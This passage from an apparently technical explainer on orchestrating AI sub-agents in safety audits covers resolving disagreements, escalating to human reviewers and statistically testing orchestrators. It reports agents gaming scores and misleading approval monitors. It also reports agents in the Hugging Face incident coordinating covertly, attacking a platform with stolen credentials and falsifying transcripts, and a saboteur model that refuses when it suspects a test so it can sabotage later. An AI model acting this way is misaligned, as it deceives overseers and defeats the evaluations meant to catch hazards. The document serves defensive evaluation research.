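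The Mythos Preview team found 266 vulnerabilities using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. Per token, the team found about three times as many. But roughly half of its findings were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within those parts, Anthropic considers the two methods comparably efficient. A team running on Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, so the choice of model made a large difference.

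Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for the arbiter. The arbiter accepted 266 findings, some of which may be wrong. If one in five were invalid, about 213 would be valid. Wrong rejections would matter more in a safety evaluation, because each one discards a valid finding. Estimating both error rates would require checking a random sample of the accepted findings and another of the rejected ones.

Without those checks, we can't tell how much the peer review or the arbiter contributed. The experiment also let the team share tools, specialize, and choose where to search. As Anthropic notes, an agent that missed a bug didn't undermine anyone else's work, so the search was easier to coordinate than an investigation in which each step relies on the last.

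The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ items with $m$ in common, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2/m$. The separate agents found 21 vulnerabilities and the team found about 133 in the same parts of the code, with 12 in common, so the estimated total is about 230. Together the two searches found about 140, which would leave about 90 undiscovered.

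This estimate is very approximate. Some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others, which makes the two searches overlap more and the estimate too low, while any invalid findings would push it up. Still, the team found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate throughout its run, which also suggests that many remained. An evaluator could use the same calculation on two separate teams of auditors, but only if they find enough problems for their lists to overlap.

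### Agents that game their own scores

An orchestrator also depends on its sub-agents to report their results honestly. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, while two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven.

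In some entries, the agents avoided the problem instead of solving it. On math tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a task that required predicting whether code was right, an agent ran the code against tests and used the result as its answer. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries.

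Even the legitimate results did not always generalize. The agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. An orchestrator that saw only the score of 0.97 would have had no reason to expect this.

A later study counted how often this kind of cheating happens. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 propose 1,601 training methods to reduce problems such as deception. AI monitors checked the code before training, and another monitor later read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), some of which fit more than one description:

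- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score.
- In ten, it created training data that imitated the benchmark.
- In eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that had to approve its plan.

Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 became a method the researchers reported.

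The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors caught. The same model ran both the researcher agents and the monitors that approved their code and confirmed the cheating, so the monitors may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could do worse.

Resubmitting the same method can distort any system that picks the best result. If repeated scores for one method have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will average about 4.6 points above the method's true score, even if every run is reported honestly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best results are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

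The same behavior could hide a hazard in a safety audit. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 30% of test runs, and a sub-agent runs the test five times but reports only a clean run. The chance of getting at least one clean run in five is 99.8%. The orchestrator could detect the omission only if it had the total number of runs, and the harness would have to record that number because an agent that chooses what to report can't be relied on to provide it.

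### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

The largest real test of AI-assisted investigation so far followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

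The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much for a small group to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large trees of sub-agents. The evaluators then tried to combine and check well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in computing credits.

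In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), an agent faked what one of its tools did or returned. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They were meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive a later human investigation.

The AI readers didn't reliably find the falsified records. An early scan for deception missed them, and the investigators discovered them only during follow-up work on their third visit. A new scan designed to find them caught 96 cases but missed several others that the investigators knew about from other evidence. METR therefore expects the true share to be somewhat higher, and can't rule out more sophisticated changes that left no trace.

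This weakens an orchestrator's most natural way to settle a conflict, checking the original transcript. If one sub-agent says a command succeeded and another says it failed, the transcript may support the wrong one. In this incident, most of the record was sound, and the message board often described what the agents had done. Without a second source like the board, a falsified transcript could be hard to tell from a real one.

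### What the AI readers got wrong

METR lists several mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a scan for agents that had considered warning a human, the AI readers returned ten examples, of which three to six were real.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

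METR considers the behavior straightforwardly malicious, so the first reader understated it, and the second reader was further from the truth. An orchestrator that averaged the two accounts, or trusted the second because it came later, would have made the error worse. Both readers ran on the same model and showed the same bias in favor of the agent they were judging.

That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR noticed no case of its analysis agents lying, but isn't confident that it would have detected one.

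The agents' work was more dependable where people could check it against something known, which they could not do for claims about what an agent intended. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had agents search for who wrote each one. The agents found a likely author for 99 and the exact action behind 93, which suggests that very little was missing. The agents also reconstructed the time of each action, with a median error of 12 seconds when checked against about 139,000 known times, although these checks favored parts of the record where known times were close together.

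Before the third visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the activity. In the first attempt to measure this coverage, the AI readers traced three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced six. A sub-agent that reports "no evidence found" after searching a large record may therefore be unable to tell whether the evidence is absent or the search was poor.

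People's time was also a bottleneck. The investigators ran 12 scans over the full set of transcripts but had little time to read or use the analysis from three of them. Important findings may have gone unread or unused as a result, a human version of the loss in the saboteur audit. Adding more sub-agents would only have given the investigators more to read.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but it also says that a similar investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without the agents. For an incident of this size, the realistic alternative was a much smaller human review, which would have missed things in the material it didn't cover.

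### Models that suspect a test

Everything so far assumes that the model under evaluation behaves as it would in ordinary use, but one transcript from the saboteur audit gives reason to doubt this. An employee, claiming emergency authority, orders a saboteur to deploy another AI model outside the company. The saboteur writes in its private reasoning that its hidden goal is to harm Anthropic and that the deployment could cause a security incident. It adds that the order may be a test, in which case refusing would build trust and might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It questions whether the situation is real, looks up the policy the employee cited, finds that no such policy exists, and refuses.

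Outwardly, the model did exactly what a safe model should do. A sub-agent could accurately report that the model "refused an unauthorized deployment," and an orchestrator would count this as evidence of safety, even though the model's reasoning shows that the refusal was evidence of sabotage. This can't be seen without the reasoning.

Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained this model to recognize tests. They warn that a more realistic saboteur might not state its goal so openly. One transcript can't show how often models have such suspicions, or whether the suspicion changed what the model did here. The researchers consider test awareness an important limitation of their audit and leave it for later research.

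The agents in the Hugging Face incident are more recent evidence that models adapt to what they think an evaluator will see. They knew their work would be graded, so they didn't have to detect a hidden test. They put great effort into making their records look legitimate because they misunderstood how the scoring worked. They seemed much less concerned that anyone would read their reasoning, where investigators later found their plans.

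Developers already recognize that a safety score can be unreliable if the model knows it is being tested. When Chen and colleagues used AI researchers to train larger models, they rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated, because such a method could have improved the score by teaching the model to recognize the audit.

Suppose a model would commit open sabotage in 0.5% of ordinary tasks. At that rate, about ten of 2,100 test transcripts would show sabotage. If the model suspects a test in 90% of them and then behaves well, about one transcript would show sabotage, and there is a 35% chance that none would. If it suspects a test 99% of the time, the chance of none rises to 90%. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts, which rescued the January audit, can't reveal sabotage that the model didn't commit during testing.

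More sub-agents would help only if some of them could test the model without raising its suspicion. If they all build scenarios in the same artificial style, the model may recognize every one as a test, and a hundred clean reports could all reflect the same mistake. Records of the model's real work inside the company would be a better second source, because they show how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

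## Re-checking, preserving dissent and escalating

When sub-agents disagree, an orchestrator can go back to the evidence, tell its readers about the disagreement, or pass the decision to a person. These options all take longer than deciding from the sub-agents' summaries alone, and any of them can fail.

### Going back to the evidence

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can settle conflicting claims by inspecting the system themselves. Each of the 600 tasks puts one agent in a simulated workspace with files, logs, screenshots and messages from other agents. The instructions identify the conflicting claims but not which is right. In one task, a cached page puts an expense claim at €850.00, while a scan of the receipt, taken four minutes later, shows €725.46. The wrong figure appears 14 times in the workspace's text, and the right one appears only in the scan.

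The agent then has to act on what it finds, for example by correcting a record or refusing a request. It passes only if it meets every requirement of the task. The best of 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 28.7% of the tasks but met an average of 66.8% of each task's requirements. (It could take up to 40 steps per task, while most of the others had 20.)

The strongest models usually found the evidence they needed. When a task required a particular image, GPT-6 Astra opened it 99.7% of the time and Claude Opus 5 opened it 92.5% of the time. But both failed more than 58% of the requirements for closing a task properly, such as releasing a locked file or handing work to another agent.

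An audit orchestrator mostly has to investigate and report, so the overall pass rates probably understate how well it would do. In one set of scenarios, the 15 models passed an average of 28.1% of the tasks that needed only investigation and 11.0% of those that also required them to fix the conflict. After adjusting for a comparison group, the researchers estimated that having to fix the conflict lowered the pass rate by 18.2 percentage points, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.052$).

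When the researchers withheld the images, pass rates fell to between 11% and 13% of their usual level, even on tasks that didn't formally require an image. An orchestrator that receives only text summaries is in a similar position, because it can't see the original evidence. Some models also did better when allowed more steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of the tasks with a limit of 20 steps and 29.2% with a limit of 40. Longer reasoning helped much less, raising Claude Opus 5's pass rate from 23.5% at its lowest setting to 25.2% at its highest.

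CLASHarness tells agents that a conflict exists, so it doesn't test whether they would notice one. It also has no conflict-free versions of its tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the conflict.

### Asking about the exact point in dispute

Re-checking everything would be slow, so an orchestrator has to choose what to re-check. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Confidence-Aware Multi-Agent Orchestration for Evaluating Multimodal Rule Compliance*, describe an orchestrator at Amazon that does this when deciding whether products meet packaging rules. One sub-agent reads catalog text and another looks at photographs, and each returns "pass", "fail" or "uncertain", with a confidence level. If they disagree and one is highly confident about something that its type of data usually shows best, the orchestrator accepts its answer. Otherwise, the orchestrator writes a question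 about the point in dispute and sends it to the sub-agent best placed to answer.

In one case, the text sub-agent couldn't tell whether a package was sealed, and the image sub-agent passed it after seeing a closed top. The orchestrator asked whether every edge was sealed. The image sub-agent looked again, found that the photographs didn't show the bottom or the front, and changed its answer to "uncertain". The orchestrator gave that as its final verdict on the rule.

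On 216 products, the system was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 75.9% when a model simply merged the two sub-agents' outputs. The paper reports this 13.9-point gain as an improvement in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but F1 rose by 10.2 points.

For safety, the number of ineligible products that passed matters more. If "positive" means eligible, the published scores imply that merging passed 28 of 71 ineligible products and the full system passed 13. These counts are uncertain because the paper's stated total of 116 ineligible products doesn't fit its scores. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the follow-up question from that of the rule about whom to believe.

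*ORBITER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to predict which order a delivery courier will collect next, which is not a safety problem. Nine prediction programs rank the available orders, and ordinary code writes a disagreement report that lists the leading candidates and how they differ. A language model then investigates with tools. For each tool call, it must name two candidates and state what result would change the comparison. An independent critic can approve the conclusion, reject it or ask for another check.

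In the paper's example, six of the nine programs chose an order that was due in eight minutes, and two chose a nearby order. The language model confirmed the deadline but calculated that the courier could collect the nearby order first and still reach the urgent one in under four minutes. It agreed with the two programs, and the courier had made the same choice.

ORBITER was right 54.8% of the time on average across four cities, compared with 50.1% for the best existing method. Replacing the language model's investigation with a weighted combination of the rankings cut accuracy by 6.1% (about three percentage points). Removing the critic cut the scores by only about 1%, which could be noise. Gathering evidence on the point in dispute therefore seems to have mattered more than having another model review the result.

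A simpler design sends every disagreement to another model. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three models judge each case and GPT-6 Astra settles any disagreement. But when all three judges make the same mistake, the case never reaches the fourth model.

In the monitor dispute, an orchestrator could have a sub-agent run the original monitor and the edited one on the same 50 deceptive transcripts. If only the original raises alarms, the report that the edit was a routine memory fix is at best incomplete. Running a new test is safer than rereading the old records, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified theirs. But rerunning a model that sabotages its work only occasionally may not settle a dispute, because the model may behave normally the second time.

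### Putting the disagreement in the report

When a re-check doesn't settle a conflict, the orchestrator should tell its readers so. Models don't reliably do this by default. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) simulated debates in a crisis committee whose AI members had conflicting information and a fixed budget. A model then summarized each debate, and another model checked the summaries sentence by sentence. The debate record supported only 28.8% of the sentences when the conflict was severe and 18.3% when it was mild.

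The proposed remedy is a gate that each summary has to pass before publication. If the record supports less than 95% of a summary's sentences, the summarizing model has to revise it. If the summary keeps failing, the program instead publishes a list of unresolved claims and conflicting sources. Revision raised the average share of supported sentences to about 60%, but the gate still blocked 75% of the summaries in severe conflicts and 60% in mild ones.

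These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the instructions pushed the summarizer toward consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. The scores also depended heavily on which AI model checked the summaries. When the same model wrote and checked them, it approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. A stronger checker rejected 63.3% of the summaries of conflicts that had no real compromise.

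Readers seem willing to accept a report without a single answer. In a small study, two-thirds of the 33 participants found the ordinary summary more fluent than the report of disagreement. But in a scenario where no compromise was possible, participants gave the report of disagreement an average trust rating of 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the summary that invented a compromise. The study didn't measure whether participants made better decisions.

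The gate checks whether each sentence has support, but it can't tell whether the report leaves something out. "Four of five sub-agents found nothing unusual" would pass with a perfect score. The report therefore also needs an entry for each serious finding. Ordinary code could copy these from the sub-agents' messages, so that the orchestrator can't drop one. An entry for the disabled monitor might look like this:

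| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model edited the safety monitor so that it matches nothing |
| Source and evidence | Sub-agent 3, with the transcript and the edited file |
| Other findings | The other four found no sabotage, but none of them opened this file |
| What would decide it | Running the original and edited monitors on the same deceptive transcripts |
| Status | Unresolved; blocks release until someone runs the test |

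The status line is there because agents in the study by Sun and colleagues often ignored warnings that had lost the label marking them as a reason to stop. Many entries will turn out to be false alarms, but the minority was right in about a quarter of the splits that He and colleagues studied. That is far too often for a safety report to omit minority findings.

### How likely a hazard has to be

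The orchestrator also has to decide when to ask a person to look. Let $p$ be the probability of a real hazard, given everything the sub-agents have reported. If the orchestrator says nothing, the expected cost is $pC_{\text{miss}}$. If it flags the case, the expected cost is $(1-p)C_{\text{false}}$, because the flag is wasted only when there is no hazard. Flagging is better when

$$pC_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)C_{\text{false}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

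If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 1/101, or about 1%. The same formula gave the earlier threshold for holding a release. But asking for a review usually does much less harm than delaying a release, so an orchestrator should escalate at a lower probability than the company would require to hold the release.

Suppose that five sub-agents each find a real hazard 50% of the time, raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and make their errors independently. The chance that at least one reports a real hazard is $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%, and the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^5$, or 22.6%. The table compares flagging a hazard when any sub-agent reports one with flagging it only when a majority do. Its last three rows cover 1,000 audits, 100 of which involve a model with a hazard.

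| | Any report | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards flagged | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Harmless models flagged | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| Missed hazards | 3 | 50 |
| False alarms | 204 | 1 |
| Total cost, if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 100 | 516 | 5,001 |

Here, flagging a model on any report of a hazard is better whenever a miss is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 models had a hazard, a miss would have to be more than about 48 times as bad.

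In the five-agent audit, these detection rates and a 10% prior give a 7.9% probability of sabotage after one report of sabotage and four clean ones. The orchestrator should escalate because this is almost eight times the 1% threshold, even though it could truthfully report that sabotage is unlikely. It doesn't need a precise prior, since the probability stays above 1% for any prior above about 1.3%.

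Five clean reports would leave a probability of only 0.4%, so the orchestrator wouldn't need to escalate. But if the sub-agents search as poorly as the weakest ones in the earlier example, the orchestrator should escalate even if none of them has reported anything.

Shared errors have a similar effect. Suppose the five sub-agents all give the same answer in 60% of cases, as in the earlier example. Flagging on any report then catches 68.8% of real hazards instead of 96.9%. A lone report is still as strong evidence as before, because in this model the sub-agents can disagree only when they answer independently. But the probability of sabotage after five clean reports is now 3.8%, well above the threshold. An orchestrator that escalates only disagreements would miss these cases, so it should also have someone check some of its unanimous clean verdicts by a different method.

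### What human reviewers miss

These calculations assume that a reviewer will recognize a real hazard. The human auditor in the saboteur audit did, but that auditor was an expert who read the original transcripts and knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. A reviewer who is giving routine approval can do much worse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its classifier.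 It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

People also miss errors when they have time to look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

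Visible failures made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect.

A wrong AI verdict can make a reviewer's judgment worse. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists some mammograms with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The size of this effect varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the rate at which people abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice was 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy. A reviewer who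 first reads that four of five sub-agents found no problem may defer in the same way.

In an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. But reducing that effort may not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their final judgments weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

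High stakes don't guarantee careful review either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers in safety-critical work reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of seven kinds of action.

None of this justifies a company leaving the decision to another model. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety events than human raters. Those models are now old, but claims that newer AI judges match human raters should also be treated with caution. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling the labels of human raters who disagree can make AI judges look as good as people or better.

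### Making escalation worth a reviewer's time

Flagging a question whenever any sub-agent reports a problem could overwhelm reviewers. If an audit asks 200 separate questions and five sub-agents investigate each one, a 22.6% false-alarm rate per question would produce about 45 false alarms for a harmless model.

The orchestrator could re-check each report and escalate only those that pass. Suppose this keeps 90% of the real hazards and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. In the 1,000 audits above, it would prevent about 163 false alarms but miss about ten more real hazards. If the reviewer is perfect and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, re-checking does more harm than good. But if the shorter queue makes the reviewer at least 11% more likely (in relative terms) to recognize a real hazard, the company would catch at least as many hazards with fewer false alarms. The fall from 17%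 to 5% in the Anthropic experiment suggests that a long queue can do much more damage than that. The report should still list the dismissed findings so somebody can check a sample of them.

Asking reviewers fewer, more substantial questions may also help. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Users seem to read the plans, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

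Reviewers can reduce deference by forming their own view first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the AI judge's label. If the two labels differ, a second reviewer sees both, along with the judge's reasoning, and decides. In the monitor dispute, a reviewer could read the edited code before learning what any sub-agent concluded. Hiding the sub-agents' names might also help, although that had mixed results with AI orchestrators.

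The orchestrator also needs to choose which disagreements to escalate. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five agents, all copies of one model, judge 1,000 online comments. Each agent had a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The researchers compared the agents' verdicts and how similar their written reasons were. The two measures combined ranked a comment that divided human annotators above one that didn't 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the split in verdicts alone and 61% for a single agent's stated confidence.

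When the agents gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, Wawer and Chudziak suspected a clash of values that more evidence wouldn't settle. In an audit, the same pattern might mean that the sub-agents are using different standards of proof, in which case a person should choose the standard. If their reasons differ, searching for more evidence may be more useful. The study predicted disagreement among people and didn't test whether escalation led to better decisions.

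The amount of human review needed depends on how well the flags match the system's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Re-checking by machine is fairly cheap compared with human review, at least on the CLASHarness tasks, where GPT-6 Astra cost $17.46 per solved task. The orchestrator can limit delay by escalating a serious finding as soon as it arrives, while the rest of the audit continues.

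The threshold formula needs a probability, and an agent's stated confidence is a poor estimate of it. In the Amazon system, some sub-agents were highly confident in wrong verdicts, so the orchestrator never asked its follow-up question. Detection and false-alarm rates from cases with known answers would give a better estimate. As a backstop, the harness could escalate any finding with direct evidence of a severe hazard, even if the orchestrator is confident it can explain the finding away.

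### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Several of these safeguards have measured results, but none of the results comes from a safety audit with an orchestrator.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based triage with a targeted follow-up question | Accuracy of 89.8%, against 75.9% for merging | Product packaging |
| Having a critic review the result | A gain of about 1%, possibly noise | Courier deliveries |
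| Blocking summaries that the record doesn't support | Support rose from below 30% to about 60% after revision | Simulated crisis debates |
| Using the agents' reasons to choose what to escalate | Modestly better than vote splits | Content moderation |
| Having reviewers decide before they see AI advice | Less reliance on the advice | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions |
| Flagging on any sub-agent's report | Calculation only | None |
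| Listing each serious finding with its evidence and a deciding test | Recommendation only | None |
| Having the harness escalate severe findings automatically | Recommendation only | None |

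## How to test an orchestrator before relying on it

A company has to test an orchestrator before relying on it, with or without those safeguards. An acceptance test runs the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it fails. Developers also look for faults by trying whatever seems most likely to break the system, but this doesn't measure how often it would fail in use.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a collection of conflicting findings that an orchestrator once resolved wrongly helps its developers but doesn't show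 how often it will miss a hazard.

### Designing the test

The company should first write down the claim it wants to support. Zhao's example, for a customer-service system, specifies the customers, the software version, the unit (one conversation about a billing dispute) and how severe a failure has to be to count. The company in that example accepts the system only if the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below 2.5%. For an orchestrator, the claim could be that it misses fewer than 1% of conflicts involving a severe hazard when it runs with a given model, prompt and harness.

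The test could then have six steps:

1. Build many small audits from realistic material, such as code, logs and transcripts.
2. Plant a conflict in most of them, and record the right answer and the evidence for it.
3. Vary the features of the conflict that might mislead the orchestrator.
4. Add audits with no conflict and audits whose conflict the evidence can't settle.
5. Run the whole pipeline with the models, prompts, tools and limits it will have in real use, and have the harness save every message.
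6. Score each stage, and compare the results with limits set before the test began.

Planting the conflict in the source material tests the whole pipeline, because a sub-agent first has to find and report it. Writing the conflicting findings directly into the sub-agents' messages takes less work but tests only the orchestrator. A company needs the full-pipeline test to support a claim about missed hazards, and can use the orchestrator-only test to find out why the orchestrator misses them.

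Someone other than the test's designer should check its answer key. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Agents scored significantly higher on the corrected set.

| What to vary | Possible settings | Weakness it could reveal |
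|---|---|---|
| Who holds the correct finding | Each sub-agent in turn, or two sub-agents with half the evidence each | Favoring one source, or failing to combine evidence |
| How many sub-agents oppose it | One, two or four | Siding with the majority |
| Severity of the hazard | Minor, significant or critical | Treating a disabled monitor like a coding error |
| Label on the source | A well-known model, an obscure one or none | Trusting a name |

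The lone dissenter should be wrong in some test cases, or an orchestrator could get a perfect score by always believing the dissenter. Each label should appear equally often on right and wrong findings, and the model behind the label should stay the same, which was not always the case in TrustFork.

The cases without a conflict measure false alarms. Some should contain findings that only seem to conflict, such as revenue figures for different years. If the orchestrator raises 15 false alarms in 300 such cases, its underlying false-alarm rate is probably between 3% and 8%. The company could create conflicts that the evidence can't settle by removing the file that would settle them.

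The mix of test cases also affects the measured miss rate. Suppose an orchestrator misses 30% of hazards that only one sub-agent reports and 2% of those that several report. A test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 16%. If lone reports make up 90% of the conflicts in real audits, the actual rate is about 27%. The company can still test rare cases more heavily, as long as it reweights the results to match real use.

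### Scoring each stage

| Stage | Question | Cases that count |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Did both findings reach the orchestrator? | All planted conflicts |
| Detection | Did it recognize that they conflict? | Conflicts that arrived |
| Decision | Did it side with the correct finding? | Detected conflicts that the evidence can settle |
| Escalation | Did it ask a person to decide? | Detected conflicts that the evidence can't settle |

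Ordinary code can score arrival by searching the saved messages for both findings, which is how Zhang and colleagues calculated Pair Recall. The stage scores show what to fix, but the company should base its claim on the overall miss rate, the share of planted hazards that the final report fails to flag. A run that ends without a report should count as a miss. In *ARIA* (2026), a study of agents that test car infotainment systems, repeated runs never gave contradictory verdicts, but some runs of the longer scenarios ended in an error with no verdict.

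The test should also check what happens after the orchestrator notices a hazard. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI judge that checked a food-ordering agent. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of those conversations failed the quality check that could block a release. That check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the judge's scores. A test of the judge's notes alone would have rated the judge far too highly. An audit can test for the same problem by planting a critical finding and checking whether it blocks the release.

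### What a test with no misses proves

Suppose an orchestrator misses a fraction $p$ of conflicts, and the trials are independent. The chance that it misses none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the orchestrator misses one conflict, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 trials.

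A good orchestrator can easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. It is more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few misses.

Repeated attempts create the opposite problem by giving an inadequate orchestrator more chances to pass by luck. An orchestrator with a miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing, but if its developers try ten versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. They should therefore tune the prompt on other cases and keep the test cases for the final version.

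The bound also applies only to the test as a whole. With five sub-agents and three settings for each of the other features in the table, there are 135 combinations, so 299 trials cover each combination about twice. Two trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%. To claim a miss rate below 1% for critical hazards that only one sub-agent reports, the company needs 299 trials of that kind.

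### Why several conflicts in one task count for less

Planting several conflicts in one audit saves money, but those trials aren't independent. If a sub-agent runs out of context or skips a folder, the orchestrator may miss every conflict that depends on it. The earlier formula for correlated votes gives a rough correction. With $n$ conflicts in total, $m$ in each task, and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes in the same task,

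$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Zhang and colleagues planted 73 conflicts in 11 tasks, or about 6.6 per task. If an orchestrator caught all 73 and the outcomes were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 4%. If outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.3, the 73 conflicts would be equivalent to about 27 independent trials, and the bound would be about 10%. If all the conflicts in a task were caught or missed together, there would be only 11 independent trials, and the bound would be 24%.

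Planting several conflicts in each task can still be worthwhile. With the same correlation, about 121 such tasks would be equivalent to 299 independent trials, while a test with one conflict per task would need 299 tasks. But planting too many conflicts in one audit could make them easier to notice.

### Comparison with a safety standard

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as detecting a hazard and raising an alarm. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the band for each level, listed in the second column. The last column shows how many independent trials without a miss would put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate below the top of each band.

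| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
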